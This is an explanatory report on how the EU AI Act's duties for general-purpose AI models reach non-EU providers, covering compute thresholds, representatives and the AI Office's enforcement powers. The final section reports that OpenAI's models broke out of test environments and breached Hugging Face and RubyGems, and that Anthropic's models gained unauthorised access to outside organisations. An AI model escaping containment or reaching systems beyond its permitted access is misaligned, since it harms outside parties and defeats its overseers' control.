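# How the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models reach providers outside the EU

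## What the duties are and when they bind a provider outside the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of these rules concern AI systems, the Act's term for finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns the models inside such products. It places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in the EU. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can enforce these duties, and it does so through its AI Office. Most leading suppliers are American or Chinese, so much of the chapter's effect depends on when it binds a company based outside the EU, in what the Act calls a third country.

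### Which models count

A GPAI model is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The Act's definition, in Article 3(63), sets no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July 2025, give one as part of the Commission's interpretation of the law. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps used to measure training computation) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation. The draft had set the threshold at 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*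 (2025). The Commission raised it because the smaller models among its reference examples came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it did not regard those models as typical of the ones the Act should cover.

The compute test is only indicative. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train is still outside the definition if all it can do is transcribe speech, while a smaller model with unusually broad abilities meets it. According to the technology news site The Stack, in 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the compute threshold and another 126 that might be.

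The Act itself sets a second threshold, a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a model above this threshold has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, and so classes it as a GPAI model with systemic risk. The provider can contest this but bears the burden of proof, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

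Developers must count the computation they spend on fine-tuning and on generating private synthetic training data, even data they discard. They do not have to count the computation that went into training a parent model used for distillation, the technique of training one model on the outputs of another. A model distilled from a stronger one can therefore be more capable than its FLOP count suggests, and the Commission can use the second route, designation, to bring such a model into the class.

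### What providers must do

Article 53 gives every GPAI provider four duties. It must keep technical documentation on the model and its training, and provide it to the AI Office on request. It must give downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems, enough information to understand the model's limits and meet their own obligations. It must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content used for training. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

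Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines, they must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack. Article 52 also requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that they will. Developers allocate computing power before they start a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute at that stage. A California laboratory that plans to sell a model in the EU may therefore have to notify the Commission before it trains the model.

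These duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, which the Commission says begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Later versions that the same provider develops from that run count as the same model. The provider must keep the documentation for all versions up to date and continue assessing systemic risk after release.

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The duties are broad, and the Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, turns them into specific measures. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance.

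Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Anthropic was also among them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, and no Chinese developer was among the 26. Meta refused outright on 18 July 2025, according to Khayat, a lawyer at UGGC Avocats.

A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act. Meta owes the same Article 53 duties as Google, but has to show by other means that it meets them. The Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It also warns that these companies may face more requests for information, since the AI Office will know less about how they work. A provider that signs only some chapters gets the benefit of signing only for those chapters.

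### The dates

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to any model placed on the market from that day on. The Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year, during which the AI Office promised to treat signatories that fell short of the Code as acting in good faith. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They need not retrain those models where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, as long as they disclose and justify what is missing.

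The Commission treats everything a provider builds on one pre-training run as a single model, so an updated version released in 2026 could have until the later deadline of August 2027 to comply if the original went on sale before August 2025. That follows from the guidelines' wording, but a provider relying on it for a heavily reworked model would be taking a risk.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, delaying the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the GPAI timetable. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm summary, still lists August 2026 for enforcement and August 2027 for older models.

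### The territorial rule

Article 2(1)(a) decides whether any of this binds a foreign company. In the wording given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, a law firm's online copy of the provision, the Act covers providers that place a GPAI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Three definitions in Article 3 give the rule its content, each leaning on the next:

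- A provider develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for payment or free.
- Placing on the market is the first making available of the model on the EU market.
- Making available is supplying the model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, again for payment or free.

The duties therefore depend on whether a company supplies its model on the EU market. Under the definitions, it doesn't matter where the company has its seat, where its servers are or where it trained the model. A company with no staff in Europe is a provider under the Act once it supplies its model to customers there, and the definitions set no minimum number of users or level of sales. A company in Paris that trains a model in France and sells it only in Brazil has not placed it on the EU market and has none of the GPAI duties.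 EU product law has long worked this way, and the Commission refers readers to its *Blue Guide*, the handbook on EU product rules, for how to interpret "placing on the market".

The Act reaches further for AI systems than for models. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) in third countries where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", but it does not mention models. Suppose a consultancy in New York runs an AI system on its own computers to screen job applicants for a client in Munich. The Act can reach the consultancy because the system's output is used in the EU, even though the system has never been on sale there. That use does not bring the company that developed the underlying model under the GPAI duties, which apply only if the model is placed on the EU market.

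### Which kinds of supply count

Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations at the head of the Act, lists several ways to place a model on the market: software libraries, direct download, physical copies, and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. The Commission's 2025 guidelines add cloud services, copying the model onto a customer's machines, web chatbots and mobile apps. A model offered in the EU through an API or a chatbot therefore counts as placed on the market even if it never leaves the developer's data centre in Texas or Guizhou. The duties also apply to a developer that sells only a finished product. If it builds its own model into a chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU, under recital 97 the model counts as placed on the market, and the model duties apply in addition to those for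 the system.

Internal use can also count. The Commission's list includes a model that a company runs in-house, if the company needs that work to provide a product or service to others, or if the work affects the rights of people in the Union. This example has the weakest link to Europe. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, describes every example as tied to the EU market, but the wording of this one does not mention that market. It is therefore unclear whether in-house use for a service sold only outside Europe would count. Under the Act's definitions it should not, because nothing would be supplied on the EU market.

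It is less clear how the Act applies to models in development. The definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but the duty to manage systemic risk applies from the start of pre-training. Orrick found no significant explanation of this phase in the final guidelines. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under human direction* that by October 2026, incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had drawn the AI Office's attention and lawyers were contesting the Act's reach.

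### When a developer keeps out of the EU

A developer may supply its model only outside the EU, but a customer may then build it into a product sold in the EU. The Commission considers the model to have entered the EU market with the product, and by default it treats the developer as the provider. If the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU, the Commission instead treats the customer that brought the model in as the provider.

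The guidelines give no example of a sufficient exclusion. A contract term that forbids EU use seems to be the minimum. It is unclear whether a developer must also block European users, or act when it learns that a customer is ignoring the term.

The Commission wants every GPAI model in use in the EU to meet the Act's requirements, so someone must be responsible for each one. The text of the Act supports this approach less well than it supports the rest of the scheme. By definition, a provider both develops the model (or has it developed) and places it on the market. In the default case, the developer counts as the provider, although its customer arguably placed the model on the market. Where there is a valid exclusion, the customer counts as the provider, although it had no part in developing the model. Both outcomes stretch the definition to avoid leaving a model without a provider. Recital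 97 supports the Commission's position somewhat, since it applies the model rules to models that form part of a system, but it does not settle who must comply when one company develops the model and another places it on the market.

A foreign firm could take that argument to court. The Commission says in its guidelines that they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until the Court rules on the point, the Commission will enforce the Act according to its own reading, so a firm that disagrees has to be willing to litigate.

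### When changing a model makes a company its provider

A company that trains an existing model further becomes the provider of a new model, in the Commission's view, only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original's training computation. If the original was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original carries systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not.

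A company that modifies a model enough to count as a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need cover only the data it added. The exception is when the original model has systemic risk. The modified version is then classed the same way, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, which of them has modified it may depend on who controls the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training.

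The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one third of the original model's training compute, and describes the test as mainly forward-looking. Compute is also a rough measure of risk. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, which changes its behavior far more than the FLOP count would indicate. The guidelines leave room to treat such fine-tuning as a significant change, because the test is only indicative. The Commission's questions and answers leave less room, since they say modifiers become providers specifically when they pass one third.

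### Copyright and training outside the EU

The copyright duty affects what a foreign company does at home more than any of the other duties. EU law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider's copyright policy to identify and respect those reservations. Recital 106 adds that this applies to any provider placing a model on the EU market, wherever the copying for training took place, so that no provider gains a competitive advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's.

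Critics object that Recital 106 exports EU copyright law. Copyright is territorial, so whether copying is lawful normally depends on the law of the place where it happens. If a company collects web pages and trains its model in the United States, American law governs the copying and may permit it as fair use, even if a European publisher has reserved its rights. Under Recital 106, the company should still honour the reservation. Training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so in practice the European rule would affect the training data for the model sold everywhere.

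Defenders of the rule can answer that it sets a condition for selling in the EU, as safety rules do for toys made abroad. It does not make copying in Texas an infringement or give publishers a claim for damages, and a company that dislikes the condition can stay out of the market. This answers the charge of overreach fairly well, but the text is still open to dispute because recitals explain a law and cannot create duties by themselves. The operative article requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law. Since copyright is ordinarily territorial, a company could argue that this law does not govern copying in the United States and that its policy need not cover such copying. The recital supports the Commission's side, but only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

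### Three foreign firms

Suppose that three companies, none with an office in Europe, each release a new model in late 2026.

The first company, based in California, trained its model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and sells API access to software companies in Milan and Warsaw. The weights stay in the United States, but selling API access to EU customers counts as supplying the model on the EU market, so the company is a provider. Because training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the company must also meet the Article 55 duties, and it should have notified the Commission when it planned the training run. A customer in Milan that builds a legal research tool on the API is the provider of that tool, but not of the model.

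The second firm, which is Chinese, trained its model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and posts the weights on a public repository that an American company hosts. People in the EU can download them from the first day, so the model is placed on the EU market. The developer, not the host, is the provider. Releasing the model for free does not exempt the firm if the release is part of a commercial activity. If the licence is genuinely open, the firm may be exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. A Dutch company that fine-tunes the weights for customer service would become a provider itself only if it used about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is far more than such fine-tuning needs.

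The third firm is South Korean and wants to avoid the Act. It licenses its model, trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, to a Canadian software company under a contract that forbids any use in the EU, including in products meant for sale there. The Canadian company builds the model into an accounting program and sells it in Spain anyway. On the Commission's reading, the model is now on the EU market and the Canadian company is its provider. The company must produce technical documentation and a summary of training data for a model it did not train, which would be very hard without the Korean firm's help. If the contract had not excluded the EU, the Korean firm would owe those duties itself, even though it had sold nothing there. If the Canadian company had kept the program in Canada and sent only finished accounts to a client in Madrid, the rule on output could still have brought its AI system within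 the Act, but neither company would have owed the GPAI duties.

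## The authorised representative in the EU

The Californian company in the first of those examples must also appoint an authorised representative before it sells API access to its first customer in Milan. The representative is a person or company established in the EU that accepts a written mandate to carry out certain tasks for the provider. Article 54 of the Act sets the rules for GPAI models. Other EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the rules on medical devices, have similar requirements. Friedl explained for the law firm Taylor Wessing in January 2025 that these requirements are meant to give people in Europe an accessible point of contact at a business based elsewhere.

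### From appointment to resignation

The provider must sign the mandate before it places the model on the EU market. It must also enable the representative to do its work, in practice by handing over documents and answering questions. The AI Office can ask the representative for a copy of the mandate, but neither the provider nor the representative has to publish it.

The mandate must cover at least four tasks, and the first is the hardest. The representative must verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met all its duties under Article 53 and, for a model with systemic risk, Article 55. The equivalent rule for high-risk AI systems, reproduced online in the European Commission's *Article 22*, requires less. There, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up two documents and carried out the required conformity assessment, the procedure for showing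 that a system meets the Act's requirements. A representative under Article 54 may have to establish whether a provider has tested its model with adversarial prompts and protected the weights from theft. Friedl notes that this can require access to a wide range of internal documents. The Article 55 duties also continue after release, so a single check at signing is unlikely to be enough, although Article 54 does not set an interval for further checks.

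The representative must also keep a copy of the technical documentation, with the provider's contact details, available to the AI Office and national authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market. If the AI Office makes a reasoned request, the representative must supply everything needed to show that the provider complies with Chapter V. It must also cooperate in any action the authorities take over the model, even when another company has built the model into its product. Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's checklist, adds logs to the material that the representative must hand over "when relevant", but only Article 22 mentions logs.

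Under Article 54(4), the mandate must let the authorities address the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider". The AI Office can therefore send its questions to, for example, a representative in Vienna without contacting the provider in California. According to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission's web page on the 2025 guidelines, representatives can also use the Commission's secure platform, EU SEND, to submit notifications of systemic-risk models and report serious incidents.

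Under Article 54(5), the representative must end the mandate if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaching its obligations under the Act. It must also immediately tell the AI Office why. The paragraph makes no exception for small breaches and gives the provider no time to correct them, so on a literal reading a representative would have to resign over an incomplete training summary. Most representatives would presumably ask the provider to fix the summary first, but the text does not clearly allow them to wait.

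### Free and open-source models

Article 54(6) exempts some open-source developers from appointing a representative. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights, information on the architecture and information on how to use the model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies with many users to obtain separate permission.

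Under the same conditions, Article 53(2) also exempts providers from two other duties, which Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* lists as keeping technical documentation and supplying documentation to companies that build on the model. Providers must still have a copyright policy and a training summary. Neither exemption applies to models with systemic risk.

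For a small foreign developer, the exemption removes most of the paperwork. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026), which releases its Apertus models openly, published a training summary in July 2026. It left only the template's standard note in the field for a representative, which says that the field applies to providers outside the Union. Switzerland is outside the Union, so the exemption is the most likely explanation, though the institute may have overlooked the field. If a developer in this position switched to a non-commercial licence for its next model, it would need a representative and the full documentation before release.

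A large developer can lose the exemption by training a bigger model. The Chinese firm in the earlier example used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train its open model. If its next model takes 1.5 × 10^25, the law presumes systemic risk, and an open licence no longer exempts the firm. It must then write the technical documentation, take on the Article 55 duties and find a representative willing to verify that it has done both. If the Commission designates a smaller model as having systemic risk after its release, the provider can no longer meet Article 54's requirement to appoint a representative before the model reaches the market, and the article sets no later deadline.

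The exemption from appointing a representative matters little to a large developer with a European subsidiary. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models, names Google Ireland Limited as the provider. Because that company is based in Dublin, it does not need a representative, whatever the models' licence.

### Whether the Commission can fine a representative

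Fines over GPAI models come under Article 101, which empowers the Commission to fine "providers of general-purpose AI models" and does not mention their representatives. Friedl claims that representatives themselves risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, because the Act counts them among the "operators" it regulates and Article 99(4)(b), part of its main provision on penalties, lists them. He is right about high-risk systems, but Article 99(4)(b) refers to representatives' obligations "pursuant to Article 22" and does not list Article 54. Friedl does not mention Article 101.

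Friedl's article makes some mistakes about GPAI models. It treats the two kinds of representative together, omits that the open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and says the duties apply from August 2026 instead of August 2025.

On the present text, a representative appointed under Article 54 probably cannot be fined by anyone. This is odd, because it has more to verify than its counterpart under Article 22, which can be fined. A better argument for liability rests on Article 99(1), which requires member states to lay down penalties for infringements of the Act by operators. That term covers every authorised representative, so a national legislature might think it could penalise one appointed under Article 54. But only the Commission can enforce Chapter V, and a national fine for failing to verify a laboratory's safety tests would require a national authority to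 judge those tests.

Courts and regulators have faced a similar question under the GDPR. Article 27 of that law requires many companies outside the EU to appoint a representative if they handle the personal data of people in the EU. Recital 80 seems to go further than Article 54 of the AI Act, since it provides that the representative should face enforcement proceedings if the company that appointed it does not comply.

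The High Court of England and Wales considered that sentence in *Rondón v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* in May 2021. An American company had published a database containing the claimant's personal data and had appointed LexisNexis's British company as its representative, according to *Article 27 representatives are not liable for the acts of controllers*, by the barristers' chambers 5 Essex. The claimant sued the representative for the American company's alleged breaches, and the judge struck out the claim. Wiggin's *High Court rules that the EU representative of a foreign data controller* reports her view that lawmakers would have made representatives' liability clearer in the operative provisions if they had wanted it. Pinsent Masons reported that she also saw a practical problem, because standing in the company's place would imply that a representative could provide the remedy itself or require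 the company to provide it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, has likewise rejected the idea that the representative is liable in the company's place. According to *Who sir?*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, the representative's own duties under the British version of the GDPR are limited to keeping records of data processing and supplying information that the regulator orders, though national laws within the EU may impose more.

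An English judgment does not bind EU courts, and this one concerned a different law, but its reasoning applies well here. A representative in Vienna cannot retrain a model or repeat its safety tests, and Article 54 contains no sentence like the one in Recital 80. EU lawmakers can also write such liability into a law when they want it. Article 13 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, states that a foreign service's legal representative can be held liable for breaches of that law.

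### How much a representative adds

The AI Office can write directly to a company in California, so a representative is most useful when the company does not reply. Someone in the EU then has a copy of the technical documentation and a legal duty to produce it. The quality of that copy depends on the provider's last update, and the representative has no power to demand a better one. If the representative fails to answer, the Commission can still pursue the provider but cannot fine the representative.

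The duty to verify could make the representative more than a postal address, because it gives an outsider a role in the provider's compliance work. But the provider chooses and pays the representative, as a client does an auditor. The representative loses its fee if it reports a breach and risks no fine under Article 101 if it keeps quiet. A firm that represents many providers has a reason to protect its standing with the AI Office, but few such firms are likely to employ people who can judge whether a laboratory has tested a frontier model properly. Many will probably check only that the right documents exist.

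When the representative resigns over a suspected breach, the AI Office learns at once that someone with access to the provider's files has concerns. But it also loses its contact in the EU when it has most reason to ask questions. Article 54 does not specify who then keeps the documentation that must be retained for ten years.

### Who has appointed one

No public register of representatives exists, but training summaries provide some evidence, because the European Commission's (2025) template requires a provider outside the EU to give its representative's name and contact details.

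The largest American laboratories have avoided the question of appointing an authorised representative by naming Irish companies as the providers of their models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists OpenAI Ireland Ltd as the provider and gives the representative as "Not applicable (provider established in the Union)". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider and gives the representative as "Not applicable". Google names its Irish company as the provider of Gemini 3 Pro and leaves the representative field blank.

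These companies may not be providers in the Act's sense, because it is unclear whether they developed the models or had them developed. Anthropic has stated that its Irish company provides the Claude.ai service in the EU, but that shows only that the company supplies the model there. If the American parent were the provider, it would need a representative and could appoint the Irish subsidiary. The current arrangement is better for the Commission in one respect, because a provider in Dublin, unlike a representative, owes all the duties itself and can be fined.

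Two other developers have appointed representatives outside their own corporate groups. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists xAI LLC of Palo Alto as provider and EDSR, in Tallinn, as its representative. The provider's name changed to SpacexAI LLC in August, but SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) still listed EDSR as representative. The Chinese developer MiniMax uses a commercial service, Prighter GmbH. MiniMax's *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists Prighter as the representative and Nanonoble Pte. Ltd., MiniMax's Singapore company, as the provider.

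There is less public evidence of whether many other foreign developers have appointed a representative. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, when enforcement began. By December, AIAL's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries, including some from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The lab listed another 46 models that it believed should have one. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Moonshot appeared on none of its lists. A missing summary does not prove that a company has no representative, because the mandate can stay private.

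Much of the writing on this duty comes from firms that sell the service. EDPO's *AI Act*, a sales page, offered a 20% discount to providers that signed up before August 2025. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* in December 2026 that the office now expects providers to have appointed a representative, which is consistent with the law. He founded Prighter, so he has first-hand knowledge of the requests and a commercial interest in promoting the duty.

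A provider that does not appoint a representative must still meet all its other duties. For GPAI models, the Commission can use Article 93 to request that the provider comply with Article 54, or restrict or withdraw the model, and it can fine the provider under Article 101. Friedl describes the omission as "formal non-compliance" under Article 83, but that article is for national authorities dealing with AI systems. Customers are unlikely to be the first to notice that a representative is missing, because Chapter V does not require companies that buy access to a model to check for one, whereas importers of high-risk systems must check that the foreign provider has one.

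Regulators have treated the failure to appoint a representative under the GDPR as serious in itself. *The bad guys do not appoint Art. 27 representatives” but get fined!*, a post by Maetzler and Sator on Prighter's blog, discusses a Dutch penalty of up to €645,000 for this failure. It also quotes the judge in *Rondón*, who called an appointment "an important signal that the controller is engaging with the GDPR". DeepSeek named no GDPR representative until late May 2025, months after Italy had banned its chatbot, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026).

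## What the AI Office can do, and what it has done since August 2026

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V. National authorities can ask it to step in, but they cannot open a GPAI case themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to change or withdraw a model, and impose fines.

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. The European Commission's Q&A page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, calls these "technical compliance dialogues" and says the Office reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. A downstream provider, such as the Milan company in the earlier example, can also prompt a formal case by filing a complaint under Article 89 against the developer of the model it builds on. Under Article 90, the Scientific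 Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can alert the AI Office to a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission's press release on the start of enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, also announced a secure channel for whistleblowers.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask any GPAI provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider or its representative must reply. A lawyer may answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for the content.

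In practice, a company that doesn't answer the Commission's first request for information seems to get a second chance. Mätzler reports that the first letters had the title "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can follow an unanswered request with another, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine. The Digital Services Act makes this distinction between simple and binding requests, but Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. The Commission could therefore fine a company for ignoring the first letter.

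Whether a provider has an office in the EU makes little difference at this stage. The Commission can search a company's premises in competition cases, but Articles 91 to 93 give it no such power, so it depends on written answers from a company in Paris as much as from one in California. If a company outside the EU does not reply, the Commission can ask the company's authorised representative for its copy of the technical documentation.

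### Evaluations and access to the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. It can do so if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The provider must then give the Office access to the model through an API or by other technical means, including source code.

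*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out the details. Access can extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot hinder the tests with a slow connection. It can also require the provider to stop logging what the evaluators do, because a provider that learned the tests could train its next model to pass them.

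The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object in writing if it doubts their independence. These requirements may leave few candidates, since much of the experience of testing frontier models comes from working for the companies that make them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as very thin.

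For a firm without an EU office, how well this step works depends on how the firm supplies its model. The AI Office can download an open-weight model, or buy API access like any other customer, and run tests without the firm's help. It cannot examine closed weights, internal safeguards or unreleased versions unless the firm cooperates. The firm can be fined for refusing, but the fine does not give evaluators access.

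### Changes, withdrawal and recall

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the authorised representative. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Finally, it can ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 for not complying.

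The Commission's power to request compliance does not cover the safety duties in Article 55. If the Commission thinks that a laboratory contains its models poorly, it therefore cannot use that power to require better containment. It has to evaluate the model first, restrict its sale, or fine the laboratory for the breach. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can also make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to the commitments procedure in EU competition law, in which a company offers remedies and the case ends without a formal finding of infringement.

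Restricting sales is the measure best suited to a company with no presence in Europe, because the company falls under the Act only by supplying its model there. A Californian developer can comply within hours by closing its API to EU customers. If it refuses, Article 93 gives the Commission little further help, because it applies to providers and includes no power to order a cloud company or a model repository to remove the model. A Chinese developer that withdraws an open-weight model cannot retrieve copies already downloaded.

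The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can do this on a preliminary finding of infringement, even before it opens proceedings. A provider might challenge this power, because Articles 88 to 94 do not mention interim measures. Articles 92 and 101 authorise the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining procedures, and a power to ban a model before any hearing arguably goes beyond that.

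### The size of a fine

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, fails to answer a request properly, refuses access to a model or does not carry out a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million faces a maximum of €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, while one with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum of €600 million.

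Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore information requests or deny access. Article 101 contains no such ceiling, and the law firm WSGR gives only one ceiling. The lower ceiling appears in Article 99, where it applies to misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

The Act is less clear about whose turnover counts. Christoph's estimate that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet assumes that the Commission can use the whole group's turnover. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover, and Google names its Irish company as the provider of its models. EU competition law usually treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking, and the Commission would probably argue for the same approach here. But Article 101 does not use the word "undertaking", so a company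 could ask the Court of Justice to limit the calculation to the subsidiary's turnover.

When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or a code of practice (European Commission, *Article 101*). The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal carries some risk.

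### The provider's rights of defence

The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under it, opening proceedings means that the Commission is considering a fine. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model or ask for changes without first opening proceedings.

Before it can fine a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The reply must be in an official EU language, and documents in other languages, such as Chinese, need a translation. The provider can ask for more time. Twenty-one days is short for a dispute about how a frontier model behaves, especially since the provider cannot see the Commission's file until the findings arrive. It then receives every document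 the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally see the unredacted file, and they may not share its contents with the company. The provider's own engineers, who may understand the evidence best, therefore normally see only the redacted version.

Article 94 adds the general safeguards of EU product law. The Commission must give reasons for its measures and, except in urgent cases, hear the provider first. If it opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them by a formal decision. It can reopen them if the provider breaks its commitments or is found to have supplied misleading information.

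The Commission has five years from the day a breach ends to impose a fine. Each request for information, request for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. For a breach that ended on 31 August 2026, the Commission would have until August 2031 if it took none of these steps. By taking them, it could extend the deadline to August 2036 at most, plus any time spent in court.

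### The first requests

The Commission first used these powers in letters that Mätzler dates to 24 August 2026. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that, according to a Commission spokesman, more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received one. They did not all receive the same questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the copyright rules. These companies had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

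The Commission sent questions about safety to a smaller group, which included some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some companies did not get these questions because the AI Office was already in close contact with them, which suggests that a letter was not necessarily a sign of suspicion.

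The letters followed two disclosures in July. OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not report an incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service, and that the Commission has acknowledged this omission.

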